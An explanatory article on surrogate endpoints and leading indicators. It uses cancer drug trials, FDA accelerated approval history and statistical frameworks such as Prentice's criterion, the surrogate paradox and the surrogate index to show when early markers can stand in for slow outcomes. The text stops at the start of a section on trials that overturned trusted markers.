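# Surrogate endpoints and leading indicators as substitutes for slow outcome feedback

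## Why slow results lead people to judge by early markers

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that people use in place of a result that would take years to arrive. Regulators license cancer drugs because tumours stopped growing for a while, well before anyone knows whether patients lived longer. Officials judge a preschool by its pupils' test scores, and investors judge a young fund by its first reported returns. Researchers have studied the practice longest in medicine, but the same problem arises wherever people have to make the next decision before they see the results of the last one. They must either accept the drawbacks of waiting or act on a guess about what the early measurement means.

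### Palbociclib and the price of waiting

In February 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved palbociclib for a common form of advanced breast cancer, before anyone knew whether the drug lengthened life. Palbociclib blocks two proteins involved in cell division, and women were to take it with letrozole, a standard hormone treatment. The evidence came from PALOMA-1, a trial of 165 women. According to *Overall survival results from the randomized phase 2 study of palbociclib*, half the women on both drugs went at least 20.2 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 10.2 months for those on letrozole alone.

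A larger trial, PALOMA-2, had a similar result in 666 women: 24.8 months against 14.5, according to the FDA's *Palbociclib (IBRANCE)*. The agency turned the early approval into a regular one in March 2017, still without survival results. The researchers presented those at a conference in June 2022, a little over five years later. Slamon, Diéras and colleagues (2024) then published them in full in *Overall Survival With Palbociclib Plus Letrozole in Advanced Breast Cancer*, with a median follow-up of 90 months. Median survival was 53.9 months with palbociclib and 51.2 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

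Ribociclib, a drug of the same class, had almost the same effect on tumour growth (25.3 months before the cancer progressed, against 16.0 on placebo), but it did lengthen life. Hortobagyi and Stemmer (2022), in *Overall Survival with Ribociclib plus Letrozole in Advanced Breast Cancer*, reported median survival of 63.9 months, against 51.4 for women on letrozole and a placebo. Researchers had the tumour-growth result by January 2016, but the survival result required data up to June 2021. Waiting for survival data would have kept an effective drug from patients for more than five years, but regulators could not tell the two drugs apart by tumour growth alone.

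Across all cancer drugs, the harm from waiting looks large. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early approval had gained 263,000 years of life for 911,000 US cancer patients by 2022, which is about three and a half months each. It also cites the drug company Merck, which credits early approval with bringing its immunotherapy pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner.

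Approving a drug on the basis of an early marker can also harm patients, including some whom the drug does not help. In PALOMA-2, 80% of the women on palbociclib developed neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Early approval can also weaken the evidence meant to show whether the drug extends life. Slamon and colleagues think some women probably left the trial early once doctors could prescribe palbociclib. By the end, the researchers had lost track of 13% of the palbociclib group and 21% of the placebo group. Still, women on palbociclib started chemotherapy about eight months later than those on placebo, which matters to patients even if they live no longer.

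### Outcomes, markers and delays

An outcome is the result a decision is meant to achieve. In medicine, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) describes it in terms of how a person "feels, functions or survives". A marker is any measurement that is available before the outcome and that people think is related to it. The feedback delay is the time from a decision until someone can observe its outcome.

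| Field | Decision | Outcome | Marker | Feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | License a drug for advanced breast cancer | Length of life | Time until the tumour grows | Six to eight years |
| Social policy | Pay for a preschool programme | Earnings in adulthood | Test scores at the end of the programme | Two decades or more |
| Investment | Commit money to a private fund | Cash returned by the time the fund closes | Returns reported in the first few years | Ten years or more |

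A marker becomes a surrogate endpoint when someone uses it in place of the outcome to judge whether an intervention works. For example, test scores are a surrogate endpoint if officials use them to declare a preschool a success, but only a marker if a teacher uses them to check how a class is doing.

Economists and managers more often use the term "leading indicators" for measurements that tend to change before the outcome does. For example, building permits rise before construction does. A leading indicator can forecast an outcome well without predicting what an intervention would achieve. If a city doubled the number of permits by issuing more to people with no money to build, the number of houses built would not double.

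US regulators grade surrogate endpoints by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" surrogate is still under study. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little trial data. A "validated" surrogate has strong trial evidence that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give LDL cholesterol as a validated example, since the FDA accepts a reduction in it as evidence that a drug lowers the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

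### Choosing, certifying and teaching

How good a marker has to be depends on how people use it. The least demanding use is choosing what to try next. Desch, Eitel and colleagues (2011), in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe a trial in which doctors gave 144 heart-attack patients the drug abciximab, either through a vein or directly into the coronary artery. Scans showed less dead heart muscle in the patients who received it through the artery. This result led researchers to start a trial of 1,912 patients that would count deaths, repeat heart attacks and new heart failure. Because nobody changed standard practice on the basis of the scans, a misleading result would have wasted only one trial.

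A marker can be useful for choosing among options without being reliable enough to certify them, meaning to declare them good enough to adopt, as the FDA does when it approves a drug. Suppose a company has ten candidate drugs, two of which lengthen life. A marker improves with both of those and with four of the useless ones. If the company runs survival trials on only those six, it avoids four trials and raises the share of tested drugs that work from one in five to one in three. But if a regulator approved the same six because of the marker, four useless drugs would go on the market.

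People and programs also learn from markers, as when a doctor adjusts doses after each blood test or a program adjusts its recommendations after each click. No single reading matters much, but the errors add up because they are all in the same direction. Over many rounds, the doctor or program drifts towards whatever moves the marker, including things that do nothing for the outcome.

Certification needs the strongest evidence because it is usually the last check. A later trial can catch a bad choice, and a test before adoption can catch a decider that was taught badly, but many people act on a certificate, often without checking further. Certification also requires knowing the whole effect, including harms. *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), which set out the FDA's rules for early approval, warned that a marker might not be causally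 related to the outcome, or that the drug might bring less benefit and more harm than expected, which only large, long trials would reveal.

The biostatistician David DeMets made a similar distinction at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023). He said that markers are important in early research, but that trials meant to show that a drug works should favour clinical outcomes. Trials don't always follow this principle. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) cites a review of 626 randomised trials in which 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome. Only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

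### How to read a trial result

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference too large to be luck must be the effect of the treatment. Comparisons without randomisation are harder to trust. *Effect of palbociclib plus letrozole on patient-reported health-related quality of life* cites a study of nearly 2,900 patients in ordinary care, in which those on palbociclib lived significantly longer than those on hormone treatment alone. But doctors and patients had chosen the treatments, and healthier patients may have been more likely to get palbociclib.

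Cancer trials use a handful of standard endpoints:

- Overall survival is the time from entering the trial to death from any cause.
- Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Doctors usually detect growth on scans.
- Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.
- Disease-free survival, common after surgery, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.
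- Pathological complete response means that, after drug treatment, surgeons remove the affected tissue and find no invasive cancer left in it.

Researchers usually compare such times with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which an event happens among people who have not yet had it, and the ratio is the treated group's rate divided by the comparison group's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In PALOMA-2 the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.576, so at any given time a woman on palbociclib whose cancer had not yet grown faced about 58% of the risk that a woman on placebo did. For death alone the ratio was 0.96.

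The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with different women. For the logarithm of a hazard ratio for death, it is roughly √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of deaths in the two groups. PALOMA-2 had 273 and 132 deaths, which gives a standard error of 0.106. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.96, and its logarithm is −0.041, so the interval runs from −0.249 to 0.167. As a hazard ratio, that is 0.78 to 1.18, the range that Slamon and colleagues report. If researchers ran the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This interval is compatible with a death rate anywhere from 22% lower to 18% higher on palbociclib.

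The standard error in the formula depends on the number of deaths rather than the number of patients, which causes much of the delay in cancer trials. To halve it, a trial needs four times as many deaths. The ribociclib researchers finished enrolling in March 2015 and had enough events to analyse progression within a year, but they had to wait until 400 women had died for the final survival analysis.

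Ribociclib has shown a survival benefit and palbociclib has not, but these trials do not prove that one drug is better than the other. Ribociclib's hazard ratio for death was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.93. That ratio differs from palbociclib's by about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is about half for a correlation of 0.7. Patients whose tumours grow slowly tend to live longer, but this correlation across patients does not by itself establish that a drug which slows tumour growth will lengthen life.

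### How AIDS changed the rules

The US route for approving drugs on markers grew out of the AIDS epidemic, though the first AIDS drug, zidovudine (AZT), did not need it. According to *Time*, the manufacturer stopped the drug's main trial after 16 weeks because 19 patients had died on placebo and one on zidovudine. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987. A former FDA official told the National Academies workshop that this approval rested on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. That is hard to accept, because the deaths in the trial were direct evidence of the drug's effect on survival.

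The main change came in 1991, when the FDA approved the HIV drug didanosine. Patients had been pressing for faster access for years, and in 1988 hundreds of activists had surrounded the agency's headquarters. BioWorld reported at the time that the FDA was relying on "surrogate markers" for the first time, in this case a reversal of the fall in CD4 counts. The rise was small, according to *TAG at 20 Part II*, a history by the AIDS activists of the Treatment Action Group, and the FDA approved the drug before the final results could show whether the rise meant any benefit to patients. This was not strictly the first time, since the FDA had long approved blood-pressure drugs for lowering blood pressure and cholesterol drugs for lowering cholesterol, but in those cases it already had good evidence connecting the marker to disease.

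In December 1992 the FDA turned the new practice into a general rule, called accelerated approval. One critic objected during the consultation that the rule would let belief replace evidence. The FDA replied that the legal standard had not dropped, because companies still needed well-controlled trials, though these could now show an effect on a marker. It conceded that deciding which markers qualify is "inevitably a matter of judgment".

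The U.S. Code section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now governs the route. The drug must treat such a condition and affect either a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" or a clinical endpoint that researchers can measure earlier than death or irreversible harm. The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the condition is and what other treatments exist. It can then require a later study, called a confirmatory trial, to verify the predicted benefit. If it doesn't require one, it must publish its reasons. If the company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence, or the trial fails to verify the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual.

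Congress tightened these terms in late 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. In January 2025 the agency announced that it "generally intends" to use that power, as the law firm Gibson Dunn reported in *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a trial counts as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and shows progress towards it.

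## What must hold for an early marker to replace the outcome

The test in US law is whether a marker is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but the law does not define what would make it so. In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", a line still quoted in their field. They meant that a correlation between the marker and the outcome across patients is not enough.

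In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming require that the marker correlate strongly with the outcome and that the treatment's effect on the marker fully capture its net effect on the outcome. Researchers can check the correlation in almost any set of patient records, but the second requirement is much harder to establish, and markers often don't meet it.

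### Three causal patterns

A causal diagram shows why correlation is not enough. Each arrow below means that one thing causes a change in another.

| Pattern | Arrows | What happens to the outcome when treatment improves the marker |
|---|---|---|
| The marker carries the whole effect | treatment → marker → outcome | It changes as the marker would lead one to expect |
| Bypass | treatment → marker → outcome, and also treatment → outcome | It may improve more than expected, improve less, or get worse |
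| Hidden common cause | treatment → marker ← hidden factor → outcome | It may not change at all |

A marker and an outcome can correlate across patients in all three patterns. People with nicotine-stained fingers are more likely to get lung cancer because smoking causes both, but washing off the stains would not lower their risk. In a cancer trial, the hidden common cause might be a slow-growing tumour, which both responds well on scans and lets the patient live longer.

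### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for using the word "surrogate". A marker would qualify only if a trial that measured it gave a valid test of whether the treatment had any effect on the true endpoint. To meet that standard, the marker has to satisfy a condition now known as surrogacy: once the marker is known, knowing who was treated adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. With W for treatment, S for the marker and Y for the outcome, the condition is

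P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Suppose two patients have tumours of the same size six months into a trial, and only one of them took the drug. Under surrogacy they have the same prospects, so a doctor who knows the tumour size can't predict the outcome any better by learning who took the drug. Researchers can check this in a finished trial by predicting the outcome from the marker and the treatment together. Surrogacy fails if including the treatment improves the prediction. If it doesn't, surrogacy may hold, or the trial may have been too small to detect the difference.

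*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that even perfect surrogacy supports inference in only one direction. If a treatment affects the outcome, it must also affect the marker, because it can change the outcome only through the marker. But it can affect the marker and leave the outcome unchanged. For example, if a marker affects the outcome only below 100, a drug that raises it from 120 to 140 won't change the outcome. Researchers therefore also need to know how the outcome varies with the marker over the range in which the treatment moves it.

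### When the treatment bypasses the marker

Suppose 1,000 people take a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the lower pressure prevents 5 deaths. The drug also damages the liver, which causes 8 deaths. The net effect is 3 extra deaths, even though the drug lowered blood pressure as intended.

In a simple linear model, the total effect of treatment is

τ = βγ + δ,

where γ is the treatment's effect on the marker, β is the marker's effect on the outcome, and δ is the effect that bypasses the marker. A short trial gives researchers γ. Older patient records may give them β. Neither contains δ, which here is the 8 liver deaths. A bypass can also be beneficial, in which case a trial that measures only the marker makes the treatment look worse than it is. DeMets and colleagues suspect that this happens with checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, because their benefits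 can continue long after the early scans.

Statisticians have tried to measure what proportion of a treatment's effect passes through the marker. A good surrogate would score close to 100%. But in the blood-pressure example, the marker accounts for −5 deaths out of a net +3, or −167%. If the liver damage caused only 2 deaths, the net effect would be −3 and the score would be +167%. The score is not really a proportion, because it can fall below zero or rise above 100%, and it becomes very unstable when the total effect is small. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) also notes that the modern methods for estimating it rely on untestable assumptions.

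### When something hidden drives both

A marker can mislead even if the treatment works entirely through it. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a compact example. Let U be a hidden factor such as general health, and let

S = W + U and Y = S + U.

Treatment raises the marker by one unit, which raises the outcome by one unit, and it affects the outcome in no other way. But among untreated people, someone whose marker is one unit higher also has one more unit of U, so their outcome is two units higher. A researcher who learned the relationship from untreated people would predict that the treatment raises the outcome by two units, twice the true effect.

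Surrogacy fails here as well. Two people can have the same marker level of 5 but different outcomes. The untreated person has U = 5 and an outcome of 10. The treated person needed the treatment to reach 5, so their U is 4 and their outcome is 9. Randomising the trial does not solve the problem, because it randomises the treatment and not the marker. For the same reason, adjusting for the marker in a statistical model is not the same as setting its level by experiment.

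### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment improves the marker but worsens the outcome, even though a better marker improves the outcome on average. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the "surrogate paradox". The blood-pressure drug is one example. The paradox can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker, if the treatment improves the marker in one group of people and the marker affects the outcome only in another.

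| Patients | Effect of treatment on the marker | Effect of having the marker on survival | Effect of treatment on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Absent → present (+1) | None | None |
| 40% | Present → absent (−1) | +20 points | −20 points |
| Average | +0.2 | +8 points | −8 points |

A treatment can lower survival even when it leaves more patients with a marker that improves survival on average. Suppose 40% of patients have the marker without treatment, and it raises their survival by 20 percentage points. The other 60% would gain nothing from it. Average survival would therefore be 8 points higher if everyone had the marker than if nobody did. If the treatment removes the marker from the first group and gives it to the second, the share of patients with the marker rises from 40% to 60%. But if survival without the marker is 50%, the treatment lowers survival from 58% to 50%.

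A researcher could not tell from the marker data that the treatment lowers survival by 8 percentage points. Among untreated patients, 70% of those with the marker survive, compared with 50% of those without it. The treatment raises the share of patients with the marker by 0.2, so a researcher who multiplied that rise by the 20-point gap would forecast a 4-point gain in survival.

Statisticians call the two groups in the table principal strata. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced this approach of grouping people by the marker values they would have with and without treatment. *Informed decision-making*, a review of statistical methods for judging surrogates, describes one of the approach's requirements as causal necessity, meaning that treatment should affect the outcome only in people whose marker it affects. The example meets that requirement because treatment changes everyone's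 marker, yet the paradox still occurs. The approach is also difficult to apply because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so researchers must infer who belongs to which group.

Chen and colleagues found that none of the main definitions of a surrogate then in use, including Prentice's, ruled out the paradox in which a treatment improves the marker but worsens the outcome. Suppose survival depends only on the marker and is 50%, 80% or 90% when the marker is at 0, 1 or 2. All untreated patients are at 1, so 80% survive. Treatment moves 60% of patients to 2 and the other 40% to 0. The average marker rises to 1.2, but survival falls to 74%, because the patients whose marker drops lose much more chance of survival than the others gain.

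Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, traced the paradox in 2013 to three sources: a bypass, a hidden common cause, and a mismatch between the people whose marker improves and the people who benefit from a better marker. Researchers can exclude it if the following conditions all hold:

- Among untreated patients, a higher marker goes with a better average outcome.
- Treatment raises (or at least does not lower) the share of patients above every level of the marker.
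- At any given level of the marker, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

Together, the first two conditions mean that untreated patients would do at least as well with the treated group's marker values as with their own. The last condition means that the treated group does no worse than untreated patients with those values would. It fails in the 60–40 example, where 50% of treated patients with the marker survive, compared with 70% of untreated patients with the marker. In the three-level example, treatment lowers the share of patients with a marker value above 0 from 100% to 60%.

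Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, see two problems with relying on such conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment may violate one without causing harm. Researchers can also check them only in a study that measured the outcome, but the danger arises in a later study that measures only the surrogate.

### From patients to trials

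One way to limit these problems is to test whether treatments with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome, rather than whether patients with better markers do better. Researchers call this relationship trial-level association, and they need multiple randomised trials to measure it.

The two kinds of association can differ greatly. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients given drugs before surgery. Patients with no invasive cancer left at surgery (a pathological complete response) had less than half the hazard of a later cancer event or death (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet a drug's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on those later events. With so few trials, the true figure could be as high as 25%, and critics objected that the trials mixed different treatments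 and types of breast cancer. Some of them argued that the strong association across patients was enough. Buyse and colleagues reply that this association cannot be enough, whatever the analysis's faults, because it does not measure what happens when a treatment changes the marker.

Even a perfect surrogate may fail once doctors begin to act on it, for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. For example, if a patient still has cancer cells after the first drug, the surgeon's report may lead to stronger treatment. A less effective first drug then sends more patients to the stronger treatment, which can raise that group's survival to match that of patients who had the better drug.

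Other markers track the outcome well both across patients and across trials. In eight trials with 21,480 patients who had early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type whose cells make too much of a growth-promoting protein, disease-free survival correlated at 0.90 with overall survival across patients. Across trials, treatment effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using this marker also saves years, because a fifth of these patients had relapsed or died after about six years, while it took about thirteen years for a fifth to die.

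The method for measuring trial-level association grew out of Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, which extended Prentice's proposals. In a single trial, researchers can divide the treatment's effect on the outcome by its effect on the marker. To use that ratio for another drug, they have to assume it stays the same, and one trial cannot show whether it does. With many trials they can plot the two effects against each other, one point per trial, and fit a line:

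effect on outcome = λ₀ + λ₁ × (effect on marker) + error.

To measure the trial-level association, researchers fit a line across trials that relates the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the marker. R², the share of variation in the outcome effects that the line explains, measures how strong the association is. To predict the effect on the outcome in a new trial, researchers put that trial's effect on the marker into the line's equation.

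Suppose, using invented numbers, that the line has λ₀ = 0 and λ₁ = 0.5 on the scale of log hazard ratios. A new drug has a hazard ratio of 0.60 for progression or death, whose logarithm is −0.51. The forecast for death alone is half that, −0.26, or a hazard ratio of 0.77. If the forecast has a standard error of 0.12, its 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.98, so the drug probably lengthens life. If the hazard ratio for progression or death had been 0.70, the interval would have extended to 1.06, and the drug might shorten life. The smallest effect on the marker from which statisticians can confidently forecast a benefit is called the surrogate threshold effect. In this example, it is a hazard ratio of about 0.62.

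The width of the interval around a forecast matters as much as the forecast, and it is easy to get wrong. A simple regression treats each trial's estimated marker effect as exact. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints*, compared several models on trials in multiple sclerosis and stomach cancer. The models made similar central forecasts, but those that allowed for more sources of error gave wider intervals. A regulator using a model that leaves out some of the error could approve a drug on an overconfident forecast.

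The two effects in each trial come from a randomised comparison, but the relationship between them across trials does not, because nobody assigned drugs to trials at random. The next drug may work differently from those already tested, and medical practice changes too. In advanced colorectal cancer, 10 trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival. At the time of those trials, patients whose cancer grew had only fluorouracil-based drugs available. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues think the growing choice of treatments after progression may weaken such associations.

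### Building a surrogate index

Economists seldom have a dozen randomised trials of similar programmes with decades of follow-up, but they often have large datasets that show how early results relate to later ones. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) worked out when such data can replace the missing follow-up.

They start with two sets of data. One comes from a new experiment, in which researchers know who was treated and can see the markers but not the outcome. The other consists of older records with the markers and the outcome, but no information about the treatment. Three assumptions connect them:

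- **Unconfoundedness:** treatment in the experiment was as good as random, at least among people with the same background characteristics.
- **Surrogacy:** in the experiment, once the markers are known, knowing who was treated adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.
- **Comparability:** the markers predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records.

The older records must also cover the range of marker values that occur in the experiment. Otherwise researchers have to guess how the marker relates to the outcome at values the records don't cover.

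With background characteristics left out for simplicity, the derivation takes four steps:

1. Because treatment was random, its effect τ is the mean outcome of the treated group minus the mean outcome of the untreated group: τ = E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0].
2. Each group's mean outcome is an average over its members' marker values: E[Y | W] = E[ E[Y | S, W] | W ].
3. By surrogacy, the treatment makes no difference to the inner term: E[Y | S, W] = E[Y | S].
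4. By comparability, E[Y | S] is the same in the older records, where researchers can estimate it. Call that estimate μ(S).

The result is

τ = E[μ(S) | W = 1] − E[μ(S) | W = 0].

The quantity μ(S) is the surrogate index, a prediction of each person's long-term outcome from their short-term markers. The treatment's effect on the index equals its effect on the outcome. If the prediction is linear, researchers can simply multiply the effect on each marker by that marker's regression weight and add up the results:

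τ = γ₁ × (effect on marker 1) + γ₂ × (effect on marker 2) + …

Suppose an experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 5. In older school records, each extra point in maths goes with an increase of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading with an increase of 0.4. An index that uses these figures as weights predicts that the chance of finishing will rise by 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 percentage points. Without the index, officials would have to decide how much a point of maths is worth compared with a point of reading.

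Several markers are usually safer than one, because together they cover more of the routes from treatment to outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges adverts by clicks. In its older data, people who click often go on to buy. If the company tries clickbait, clicks rise but interest in the product does not, so an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave. Extra markers may still miss some routes, however. For example, smaller classes might also improve children's persistence or behaviour, which affect earnings but may not show up in test scores.

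### Why short-run data cannot confirm the assumptions

Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in this setting, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. In the blood-pressure example, the experiment would show that the drug lowers blood pressure, and the older records would show that people with lower blood pressure die less often. Both datasets would be the same whether the drug caused no liver deaths, 8, or 80.

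If an assumption fails, researchers can write a formula for the resulting error, but it contains quantities that the short-run data do not supply. When surrogacy fails, the error is a weighted average of the bypass effects at different levels of the marker. When comparability fails, the error also depends on how strongly the treatment shifts the markers, and this error disappears if the treatment does not shift them. If the outcome can in principle take any value, as a change in wealth can, then without surrogacy the data are consistent with an effect of any size. For yes-or-no outcomes, the data do limit the possible effects, but the range can be very wide. When Athey and colleagues tried their method on a job-training trial, they estimated with the index that employment rose by 6.1 percentage points. Without surrogacy, the effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

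One response is to state how far an assumption might fail and recalculate. *A surrogate endpoint-based provisional approval causal roadmap, illustrated by vaccine development* does this for comparability with a bias function, which specifies how much the outcomes of untreated people in the new trial may differ from those of similar people in the earlier study. Researchers can then see whether a vaccine would still look effective under pessimistic values, though someone has to choose those values.

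Researchers can use long-run data to test the assumptions, but only for treatments whose long-run outcomes are already known. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices. For each kind of programme, researchers would record the smallest set of markers that had reproduced the known long-run effects of earlier programmes. The library would make surrogacy more believable for a new job-training programme if that programme worked in much the same way as the earlier ones.

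### Resilience to the paradox

Hsiao and colleagues take a related approach to the surrogate paradox. They use an earlier study that measured both the marker and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the marker. Because the relationship between marker and outcome may not carry over unchanged, they generate many alternatives that differ from the earlier study's by a controlled amount. Each alternative implies a treatment effect on the outcome in the new study. They call the share of those effects that are harmful the "resilience probability". The name is slightly confusing, because a high value means the paradox is a real possibility.

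In a simplified example, the old relationship predicts that a new treatment will improve the outcome by 6 points. The researcher then shifts the outcomes of treated patients up or down by a random amount. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points, about 7% of them make the treatment harmful. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 27% do. Hsiao and colleagues also calculate a resilience bound, a pessimistic estimate of the effect that signals possible harm if it is negative. A third measure, the resilience set, contains the alternative relationships under which the bound stays above a chosen level.

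The method needs only one earlier study, whereas older ways of estimating the risk of the paradox need many trials. But its answer depends heavily on how much change the researcher allows, and the new study contains no outcomes from which to learn the right amount. A doctor would accept the 7% if they thought the new drug worked like the old one, but not if they suspected a new side effect.

### Simulated failures

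Researchers set the true answer in a simulation, so they can measure how far a method's estimates fall from it. Chen compared seven methods across eleven kinds of simulated experiment, modelled on tests that online companies run. In the main version, a company has early markers for all 10,000 enrolled customers but outcomes for only a random fifth of them.

When surrogacy held, the index's typical error was about a third of the error from using the available outcomes alone. In a version where customers joined over four weeks and outcomes took two weeks to arrive, the company could get as precise an answer from the index after two and a half weeks as from the outcomes after six.

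Chen then let part of the treatment's effect bypass the marker. When a fifth of the effect did so, the index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 68% of runs. When three-fifths or more did, the intervals never contained it. Even the one-fifth bypass made the intervals miss often because the index's error, though small, was large relative to its standard error. The true effect was 0.1875 and the index's estimate was about 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.024, so the estimate was typically off by one and a half standard errors.

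Changes over time caused similar errors. When Chen fitted the index to older data and then raised the marker's effect on the outcome from 0.5 to 0.7, the intervals contained the true value in 31% of runs. In another simulation, the marker lowered the outcome but the treatment also had a large benefit that bypassed the marker, and the index predicted harm from a treatment that helped.

A company that has some real outcomes can use them to correct its predictions. It predicts everyone's outcome from the markers, measures how wrong the predictions are for customers whose outcomes have arrived, and adjusts the estimate by that error. In Chen's simulations this method, called prediction-powered inference, kept the coverage of its intervals close to 95% however much of the effect bypassed the marker. It gained less precision than the index, cutting the error from using the available outcomes alone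 by a little over a quarter, compared with about two-thirds for the index when surrogacy held. The correction also depends on having outcomes from a random group. Customers who joined first may differ from those who joined later, and the method can fail if the treatment's effect changes in between.

The company could also compare the corrected estimate with the index and treat a large gap as a warning, but Chen found that this test often gives no warning when one is needed. When a fifth of the effect bypassed the marker, the test detected the problem in only 13% of runs. In experiments with 10,000 customers, a bypass of between 9% and 37% of the effect was large enough to make the index's intervals wrong but too small for the test to detect most of the time. With 100,000 customers, the range was 3% to 16%. A larger sample makes a given bypass easier to detect, but it also narrows the intervals,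 so a smaller bypass is enough to make them wrong.

These simulations show how much harm a bypass of a given size would do, but not how often real treatments have one. The simulated decision-maker is also fairly lucky to have a fifth of the outcomes already. Someone judging a preschool by test scores has no long-term outcomes for its children, so they cannot run the test or make the correction.

### Where the theory runs out

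With these methods, researchers can work out what follows from an assumption and how badly it would have to fail to reverse a conclusion. The blood-pressure drug is harmful overall if its side effects kill more than 5 people per 1,000. Researchers would need to know how the drug affects the liver to tell whether it has such side effects, and more blood-pressure data can't show them that. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenges in Statistics* that the assumptions behind causal conclusions are "by their nature untestable" and require strong knowledge of the subject.

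Knowledge of biology is incomplete too, so DeMets and colleagues recommend combining it with evidence from past trials. They accept blood pressure as a surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it, and cancer recurrence or death in trials of fluorouracil-based treatment after surgery for colon cancer. But they warn that a marker validated for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class, and that results in adults may not apply to children. For example, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival were already familiar markers from chemotherapy trials when researchers began testing checkpoint inhibitors, which act on tumours differently. Across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation with effects on overall survival was only 0.57 for effects on tumour response and 0.42 for effects on progression-free survival.

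## Drug trials that overturned a trusted marker

Several times, doctors have trusted a marker for years before a large trial found that a drug that improved the marker did nothing for the outcome, or made it worse. In some cases the marker did not cause the disease. In others, the drug did harm through a mechanism the marker did not reflect, the benefit was too small to matter, or researchers had assumed that a link between marker and outcome seen with one class of drug would hold for another.

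| Drug | Marker | Approved on the marker? | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide, flecainide | Irregular heartbeats | Yes | Harm by another path |
| Torcetrapib | HDL cholesterol | No, it failed first | Marker off the causal path, and harm by another path |
| Rosiglitazone | Blood glucose | Yes | Harm by another path, and a relation borrowed from other drugs |
| Bevacizumab in breast cancer | Progression-free survival | Yes | Benefit too small or too brief |
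| Aducanumab | Amyloid plaque | Yes | Benefit small, if there was one |
| Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena) | Preterm birth | Yes | The effect on the marker did not repeat |

### Irregular heartbeats and sudden death

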